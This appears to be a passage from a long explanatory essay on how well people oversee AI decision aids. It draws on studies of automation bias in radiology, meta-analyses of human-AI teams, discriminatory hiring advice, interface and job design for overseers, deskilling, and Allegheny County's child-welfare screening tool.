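Let p be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The overseer fixes a share p × H of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − p) × F. Oversight therefore reduces the number of errors only if

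p × H > (1 − p) × F.

Dividing both sides by p × F gives H / F > (1 − p) / p. When 5% of outputs are wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to flag a wrong output as a correct one. If her hit rate is 60%, her false-alarm rate must stay below about 3.2%. When 1% of outputs are wrong, the ratio must exceed 99, so at the same hit rate her false-alarm rate must stay below about 0.6%.

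This is why a more accurate AI is harder to improve on. The overseer who cut the errors from 50 to 39 would increase them from 10 to 24 if she worked in the same way with a system that is wrong 1% of the time, because she would have fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to change by mistake.

An overseer may also catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people reading medical scans miss more cases of a disease as it becomes rarer. He was discussing tumours, but an overseer who goes for days without seeing an AI error seems to be in a similar position. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which a computer aid weakened this effect when its marks were accurate, but led people to miss more cancers when they were inaccurate.

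The rule so far treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that fixing a wrong output avoids a harm of size B, and overriding a correct one causes a harm of size C. Oversight is then worthwhile if p × H × B > (1 − p) × F × C. The overseer in the first example fixed 30 errors and created 95, so she does more good than harm if an uncorrected error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless override. A hospital might easily accept that ratio if its radiologist rechecks scans the CT tool passed as clear, because a missed bleed can kill and an unnecessary second look takes a few minutes. But if she dismisses the tool's correct warning of a bleed, the needless override causes a missed bleed.

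An organisation can also change p by choosing which outputs the overseer sees. Suppose the system in the example marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. If the overseer with the 10% false-alarm rate reviews only those 200, she fixes 24 errors and creates 16, which leaves 42 instead of 115. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, that answer goes through automatically. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. The selection has to be good, though. Wolfe points out that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer and software sets aside half of the scans, the prevalence in the remaining half can rise to at most 0.8%.

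### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Some of the clearest measurements of these rates come from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings. A screen displayed a category supposedly chosen by a new AI system, which was actually simulated. The simulated system gave the right category for the first ten mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

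When the AI system's suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in 19.8% of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8% and the very experienced in 45.5%. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups had eleven members each and averaged five and 13 months of mammography experience, respectively. The very experienced group had five members, who averaged almost eleven years. The inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a median score of two.

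By the rule above, even the very experienced group was barely more accurate than the system's suggestions alone. They corrected between five and six of the 12 wrong suggestions, but gave wrong ratings in about five of the 28 cases where the suggestion was correct. The inexperienced group corrected two or three of the 12 and got between five and six of the 28 wrong. The system was wrong 30% of the time, so it should have been easy to improve on. However, BI-RADS has several categories, and a rating that is off by one step doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

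The experiment also did not include unaided reading for comparison, so it is unknown how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the percentages to ordinary practice because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product with a high error rate.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, supplied the missing comparison between aided and unaided reading. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial software from the company Lunit. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked. The median reader found 71% of those 14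 cancers unaided and 39% with the software. When the software marked nothing, many of these experienced readers no longer saw, or no longer acted on, cancers they could find unaided.

The results for the healthy cases are harder to explain as deference. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women with the software, up from 21% without it, whereas following its wrong marks should have led them to recall more of these women for further tests. Perhaps the software raised their threshold for recalling anyone. It displays a suspicion score from 0 to 100 with each mark, and a low score could reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which the software made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious in this case without the software, but only two did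 with it. The order of the sessions may also have contributed, since everyone read the cases unaided first.

The unaided figure of 21% means that, without help, the readers wrongly recalled most of the healthy women whom the software also got wrong. The researchers hand-picked the cases, so the overlap may be smaller in practice. Still, it suggests that an accurate system's errors may often be ones a human checker would make too.

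Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes and found slightly fewer fixations on the cancers the software had missed, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane treats the eye-tracking data as the explanation for the missed cancers. A drop of about 6% seems too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points on its own. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was not cancer.

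Pesapane led a similar experiment, published in 2026 and summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed the altered recommendations in 36.1% of cases. When they decided first and saw the advice afterwards, they changed a correct decision to match the wrong advice in 33.9%. The least experienced followed wrong advice most often, but the most experienced still did so in 30% of the cases where the advice came first. (Heatmaps that showed where the AI had "looked" roughly halved these rates.)

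Experience gave more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI wrongly marked a healthy scan, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called it unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. With only 30 ratings in each group, the study can't show that experts are immune. Experts may also find it easier to dismiss a mark on a healthy artery than to find an aneurysm the AI missed.

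Radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) still detected cancer more accurately overall with AI support. Technology Networks reports that 12 radiologists took part and that half of the 150 cases contained cancer. With AI, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but it could make a radiologist miss a cancer somewhere else. Average accuracy can therefore improve while overseers become worse at their job of catching the AI's mistakes.

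### Conditions under which people catch errors

Some radiologists have been quite good at correcting an AI. Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had a commercial AI replace the first reader in about half the cases. Four radiologists then acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could confirm, remove or add marks. The study randomised whether they were told that a person or the AI had made the first reading.

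Across human and AI first readers, the reviewers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (a hit rate of about 48%) and changed 68 of 1,314 correct ones to wrong ones (a false-alarm rate of about 5%). This reduced the number of errors from 446 to 301. The odds that they overturned a wrong reading were about twice as high when the AI had made it as when a colleague had. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

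The second readers did detect errors, but in favourable conditions, since the first reading was wrong a quarter of the time. If their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same and all errors counted equally, they would do more harm than good once the first reader's error rate fell below about 10%. Most of their corrections removed false marks from healthy breasts. They caught 20 of the 52 cancer findings the first reader had missed, but dismissed 13 correct ones, all of which the AI had marked. Their extra scrutiny didn't make up for the AI's weaker first readings. The final decision was correct in 80.8% of cases when the AI had read first and in 85.0% when a radiologist had. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

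The type of error mattered too. The second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Harmless deposits may be easier to recognise. The readers had also practised for half an hour before the study and received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. Gaube and colleagues note that whether people detect an error depends on how detectable it is as well as on their ability. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, who overrode many of their tool's errors, had information of their own to compare with its score.

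People don't necessarily learn from experience with a bad system. In an experiment that researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, participants kept following poor algorithmic recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same article mentions drivers who took over from their autonomous cars in time and millions of people who have spotted factual errors in chatbots' answers. But nobody knows how many errors those chatbot users missed, so their successes are weak evidence of how reliably they detect errors.

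### Human-AI pairs compared with the better of the two

The radiology experiments are small and cover only one field. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an overseer does when signing off.

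The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If only performance on the measured task had mattered, the average experimenter should have used just the people or just the AI, whichever did better.

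The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People were right 55% of the time on the reviews, and people and the AI together were right 69% of the time. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

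Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In signal detection terms, they are more sensitive to its errors. This gives quantitative support to Green's objection to asking staff to correct a system that outperforms them.

The meta-analysis does not show that people should stop overseeing accurate systems. It compares average performance, which gives little weight to an overseer who lets many small errors pass but stops one catastrophe. Its results also varied greatly between experiments. Most participants were making a decision with the AI's help, without the training, authority or time that a designated overseer might have.

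The AI systems in that analysis were mostly older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis, restricted to generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

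The method gives some reason for caution. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal reliability test. The analysis also excludes unpublished work, and only a small subset of experiments tested the AI alone.

These figures also don't isolate how often people catch a language model's errors. The worked example has a single yes-or-no output, but a language model's answer may be partly right, and an overseer may have to check a dozen claims in one paragraph. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes people defer to generative models more readily, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

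### Discriminatory advice

Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory also applies to unfair outputs, once somebody has chosen a standard of fairness for counting hits and false alarms. The standard has to be chosen because people can disagree about whether a shortlist is unfair, whereas a biopsy can settle whether a diagnosis was wrong.

The Joint Research Centre study that the EDPS cites, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. The researchers first asked 528 people to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models on the results. The "generic" model used gender and nationality to predict performance, while the "fair" model left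 both out. Each model was a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, rather than a language model.

Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between two applicants in each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic model. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the score, so a participant could see a plus next to "male" and a minus next to "female".

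In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing at random between two applicants would match the AI half of the time, so the researchers describe the result as algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. Participants would usually have earned more by always following either model, and they earned no more with AI than without it.

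Participants rejected much of the AI's advice, but it still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair model. The generic model led them to favour men instead and to discriminate against Italian applicants.

The researchers' warning about the generic model didn't prevent this. A warning also wasn't enough in a chest X-ray experiment described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review. Clinicians in that experiment followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

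Failure to notice the discrimination probably explains only part of the result. Gaudeul and colleagues paid participants according to the performance of an applicant they had chosen, so someone who thought that men would do better had a financial reason to prefer them. In signal detection terms, such an overseer can be able to recognise an unfair recommendation but set her threshold for rejecting it so high that she lets it through. The finding that participants put their company's interests first comes from interviews and workshops with 13 of them, who also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer might get different results by rewarding fairness, but this experiment didn't test that, and adding up numbers for a few euros is very different from a real job.

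## How interface and job design affect oversight

On-screen explanations of the AI's advice didn't prevent discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Designers can also try to help people catch an AI's errors by displaying its confidence, asking for the person's own judgement first, making people wait, or offering a short list of answers instead of one. Many experiments on these measures take an hour or less, but an overseer may do the job for years, so the design of the job matters as well.

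### Explanations

An explanation might highlight the words that led an AI to call a review positive, list the factors behind a credit score, or give a sentence or two of reasoning for an answer. Explanations like these are meant to help people recognize a bad answer by showing them the bad reasons behind it.

Early experiments seemed to support this, because people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone would have done even better in those experiments, so participants could improve just by agreeing with it more often. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission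 test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

Some participants worked alone. The rest saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of these also saw some kind of explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made people less willing to disagree with the AI without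 making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less.

They also tried to improve the explanations. In one version, a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, but people did no better with these than with the AI's own highlights. In another, the screen showed evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the low-confidence advice less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their final answers were no more accurate.

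More recent work attributes the problem to effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, notes that explanations have often led people to rely on AI too much, and that people weigh the benefit of thinking hard against the effort it takes. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking it took less effort than doing the task themselves. This may be why highlighted words helped so little with the beer reviews. Participants still had to read the whole review to find out whether the AI had missed a negative ending. A link to the sentence that supports a chatbot's claim makes checking easier, if the source exists and the reader opens it.

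Another approach is to adjust the explanation to how much the person currently trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose 30 synthetic patients with a simulated AI, and laypeople answer 30 science questions. For each case or question, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

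The researchers then showed arguments for the AI's advice when trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. In the best case, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. The method would be hard to use outside the laboratory because it depended on people reporting their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead but couldn't do so accurately. Their participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, whereas a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result and may never hear about a patient she cleared.

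### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the overseer a number, such as "87%", or a warning when the AI is unsure. It takes almost no time to read and can help the overseer decide what to check. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made eight errors on each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone who carefully checked only those 25 could have caught nearly all the errors.

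This works only if the confidence scores are *calibrated*, meaning that the AI is right about 80% of the time when it shows 80%. The AI's raw scores in that experiment were poorly calibrated, so the researchers had to correct them. With the corrected scores, people and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks. However, nobody in the experiment received the AI's answers without the scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the scores.

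Other results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how people used an AI's advice before and after the researchers added some form of support. When the AI's confidence was displayed, they followed correct advice more and wrong advice less, though people in the study still tended to follow wrong advice. In an experiment on choosing food, adding a message about the AI's uncertainty to an explanation made no significant difference.

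A confidence display doesn't flag errors the AI makes confidently, such as the eighth error in each set of reviews. An overseer who used the scores to save time would have let that error through. Overseers are most needed for these errors, because software could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reader without them.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported the food experiment in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI, which they apply to everything it suggests. To interrupt this habit, they borrowed *cognitive forcing functions* from medicine. These are steps that make someone think at the moment of decision, such as requiring a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

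The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates in each one with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the advice immediately. The others were given one of three forcing designs, in which they had to decide before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Results didn't differ significantly between the three designs, so the table combines them.

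| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately almost never found the right ingredient, although about half of the people without AI did. Forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss but made practically no difference across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants with a forcing design picked the right ingredient in roughly 67% of meals, versus 72% for those without one. Forcing may therefore have made people more willing to disagree with the AI in general, which would help most where a missed error does much more harm than a needless override.

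It is less clear how much forcing annoyed people. Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But average ratings for trust, preference and difficulty were not significantly worse with forcing than with simple explanations. The only significant difference was that participants found the system more complex with forcing, rating it 2.95 instead of 2.64 on a five-point scale. The evidence for the trade-off is mostly a correlation. People who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, which could be due to differences between the people rather than the designs.

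People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from cognitive forcing than other participants did when they had to get both the ingredient to remove and its replacement right. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally.

In other studies, asking experts for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice has failed to protect them from wrong advice. The radiologists in Pesapane's experiment changed correct decisions to match wrong advice almost as often as they followed wrong advice that was shown first. The doctors who accepted 26% of misdiagnoses had also given their own diagnosis beforehand. People who answer first can see that they disagree with the AI, but not which answer is right. They also have to do the whole task unaided, so the deployer loses much of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

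A less demanding version asks people a few questions about the AI's output. In *Engaging with AI*, people were better at telling good advice from bad when the AI asked them reflective questions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions on longer documents. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, one had to consider what would happen if a step changed, one did both, and one answered no questions.

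The group that answered assumption questions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that these questions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group, which accepted the most, and neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the result for accuracy reversed, and the assumption questions more than halved the odds of a correct assessment compared with no questions. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either kind of question to none. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so a deployer who relied on user satisfaction might have chosen the version whose users accepted the most flawed drafts.

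### Forced pauses

During the 30-second wait in the food experiment, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image. The wait was meant to give them time to form their own view, so they could check the advice against it. This worked about as well as making them write down an answer first. But for a radiologist with 100 scans to read, 30 seconds per scan adds 50 minutes to the day. Constant interruptions may also become less effective as users tire of them, as can happen with approval prompts for AI agents.

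Srinivasan and Thomason reduced this cost by adding a ten-second pause only when people had reported high trust in the AI. The pauses made people accept fewer wrong answers. They didn't help when trust was low, presumably because someone who already doubts the AI needs a reason to believe it, and a pause doesn't provide one.

Extra time doesn't always lead to better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, but they also tended to follow the AI more when it was wrong. This second result is only a trend, and these people chose to take longer, so a forced pause may have a different effect. Still, someone who is afraid of making a mistake may spend the extra time persuading herself that the AI is probably right.

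### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, the method that Sterz and colleagues describe, gives an overseer a short list of likely answers instead of one. The CT tool could list "bleed" and "calcification" and leave out every diagnosis to which it assigns a very low probability. The radiologist then needs to look at the image to choose between the remaining options, rather than decide whether to trust a single verdict.

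In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez report an experiment with 2,751 participants. People did better when they had to choose from such a list than when they could also pick something else, apparently because they too often picked an answer outside the list when it contained the right one.

If a binding list contains the right answer 95% of the time, then in the other 5% of cases the person can't correct the AI's error, even if she knows the right answer. Average accuracy may still improve, because the list prevents more human mistakes than it causes. For a high-risk system, the inability to correct these errors is hard to reconcile with Article 14, under which overseers must be able to disregard the output in any particular situation. The provider could add an "other" button, but that might lose part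 of the benefit.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Improving the screen an operator monitors doesn't change how often something happens on it. In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. These tasks include watching for rare faults, although people struggle to pay attention to a screen for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

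The operator must also take over when the automation fails. Failures happen mostly in unusual situations, which require more skill than normal ones, but the operator has had little practice since the machine took over the routine work. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most investment in training. Someone overseeing an AI system that is wrong once in a thousand cases is in a similar position. She has few errors to learn from, and her employer sees little reason to pay for training.

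### Five characteristics of good oversight work

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, looked for ways to make such a job more bearable and the people doing it more attentive. They used five characteristics of good work from organisational psychology. Work is *stimulating* if it is varied, uses several skills and seems worthwhile. It offers *mastery* if people know their role, understand the system and find out how well they are doing. It is *autonomous* if they can decide when and how to do it, and *relational* if it connects them with colleagues and with the people it affects. It is *tolerable* if the workload is manageable and their duties don't conflict.

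The researchers held workshops with twelve people who had grading experience, in four groups of three. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee a language model's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading the answers themselves and comparing the results, but soon realised they couldn't finish. One said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old habits. Participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless.

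Participants felt better when they chose a narrower goal. One looked for students who would fail because the AI had been too strict, and found this more satisfying than taking points away. That participant argued that getting too many points doesn't hurt a student. A university might disagree, since an overseer who checks only for strictness leaves the AI's overly generous grades uncorrected. Oversight can therefore feel meaningful to the overseer and still miss one of the two kinds of error it is supposed to catch.

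The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. They added filters for borderline cases and reminders to stop after a certain time. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade and kept only a button to finish the whole task. They did this because the button for each grade encouraged people to grade everything again. Leaving it out makes the role clearer, but it would also let someone approve all 82 grades with one click. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers with other tutors, and another depicted the AI as a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. The 2025 workshop paper warns that treating the AI as a colleague may satisfy a social need while making people less critical of it.

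The researchers drew on the workshops and the psychological literature to derive twelve points for designers to consider, such as how an interface shapes the way overseers see their role and how it shows them the effect of their interventions. They call these "points for reflection" because the points can conflict. For instance, telling overseers how many tests they haven't checked is useful feedback, but it may push them back into grading everything. The workshops show what people want after 20 minutes of oversight, but not whether the paper designs would help anyone find more errors.

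### Three months with eight tutors

Some of the same researchers tried these ideas in a real job, with the eight statistics tutors Faas and colleagues followed for a semester. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors had to comment on at least five of the AI learning assistant's conversations each week. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant that semester, so the tutors could read only some of them.

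At the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors disliked the repetition, felt cut off from the students and didn't know whether their comments had any effect. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They had few complaints about their freedom or the workload. They mentioned the task less and less in the weekly meetings. From week nine, they used an interface with six changes.

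| Change | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select chats, for example by length | Seven tutors valued the control, and the task became less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Put a chat and a comment on a page that all tutors could see | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Tutors who used it wanted feedback more often |
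| Save for later | Let tutors mark a chat and return to it | Attracted little discussion, but one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with others |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a problem | Allowed more direct corrections, but students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| Change in the assistant's behaviour | Revised the assistant's instructions in line with the tutors' earlier comments | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but happened only once |

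The filter and peer sharing helped most. Peer sharing gave tutors an approved way to exchange anonymised chats, which they had already been doing through private channels. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery after the changes. But nearly all of them rated the task as no more relational than before, or less so, even though they liked peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made the tutors notice how much contact was missing.

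The tutors still couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered, and for most of the semester it hardly did. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting the comments affect what students saw. The researchers therefore used them only once, in week nine, to make the assistant's background explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. Until then, a tutor could point out the same fault for weeks and still see it in the next chat. Tutors might notice that the assistant had changed after week nine, but they couldn't trace the change to a particular comment. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had very little causal power.

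The tutors also had no agreed standard for how much help the assistant should give, and one noticed having criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. Without a standard, they couldn't have judged whether the assistant had improved, even if they had seen it change. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show overseers where they disagree, but someone with authority over the assistant has to decide what it should do.

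The tutors were few, seven were men, and all worked on the same course and used the new interface for only about three weeks. They received all six changes at once and there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell which change affected which rating. The end of the semester may also have made every task feel more demanding. The study asked how the tutors experienced the work, so a tutor who enjoyed it more may not have found more of the assistant's mistakes. The reasons for the tutors' doubts apply more readily to other workplaces than the ratings do. Overseers will probably have similar doubts wherever comments disappear into a queue and nobody defines a good answer.

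Several tutors liked the task because they learned from the assistant's answers, but the researchers warn that this could make them judge the assistant less independently.

### Losing the skill to check

Overseers who were experts before the AI arrived can also lose some of their independence if they stop practising. The clearest figures come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths, counting only the examinations that doctors performed without it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months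 after.

If the AI caused this drop, a doctor whose software crashed would now be worse at finding adenomas than before the AI was introduced. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have kept the skill but become less watchful because they were used to the software's prompts. An employer would want to know which it was, because retraining might do little for a doctor who can still recognise a growth but no longer looks as hard.

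Upol Ehsan and colleagues followed such changes for longer, in a year-long study of AI use in radiation oncology, where specialists plan how to direct radiation at a tumour. The work became more efficient at first, but over time the specialists' judgement grew duller, which the researchers call "intuition rust". Faas and colleagues count this among the few studies that follow such work over a long period, and note that it deals mainly with the decline of mastery and autonomy. The study can describe how the loss develops and how specialists experience it, but it gives no figure comparable to the one for colonoscopy.

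Long before people lose any skill, they may also put less effort into thinking. Ghosh and colleagues cite a survey in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities kept checking. The survey measured confidence and critical thinking at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, having them practise on a simulator. Similarly, a radiologist could read some scans each day without the CT tool. The graders in the 2025 workshops were frustrated because they tried to redo all of the AI's work in the time allowed for checking it. Setting aside time for them to redo a small share of it would keep them in practice and let their employer regularly measure how well they still do without the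 AI.

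## How public service workers use algorithmic advice

Since August 2016, call screeners at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used an algorithm, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), to help them decide which families to investigate. The county has let outside researchers analyse its records and watch its staff at work, so research on the AFST shows in unusual detail how public servants treat algorithmic advice when handling hundreds of real cases.

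### From the phone call to the decision

The process starts when someone, such as a teacher or relative, calls to report a concern about a child. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. Most reports allege neglect, and the county can choose which of these to investigate. The screener takes down the details, looks up the family's history in the county's database and runs the tool, which displays a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to "screen in" the report (open an investigation), and a supervisor makes the final decision.

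The first version of the tool combined two predictions. One model estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if it did. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the current tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Neither version estimates whether the allegation is true or whether the child is in immediate danger.

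If the foster care score is 18 or higher, the screen labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor can still close the report if she documents her reasons. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors closed the reports of 21% of the children with this label. A second version, introduced in late 2018, added a similar label for the lowest-risk reports that makes closing them the default.

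Researchers differ on whether screeners see the score before or after they make their recommendation. Cheng and colleagues say the recommendation comes first. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, say the score comes first, although the two papers share most of their authors and both describe visits to the same office. The order may not matter much in practice. Kawakami and colleagues watched one screener change a recommendation from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, even though the screener had told them that the score had never done this.

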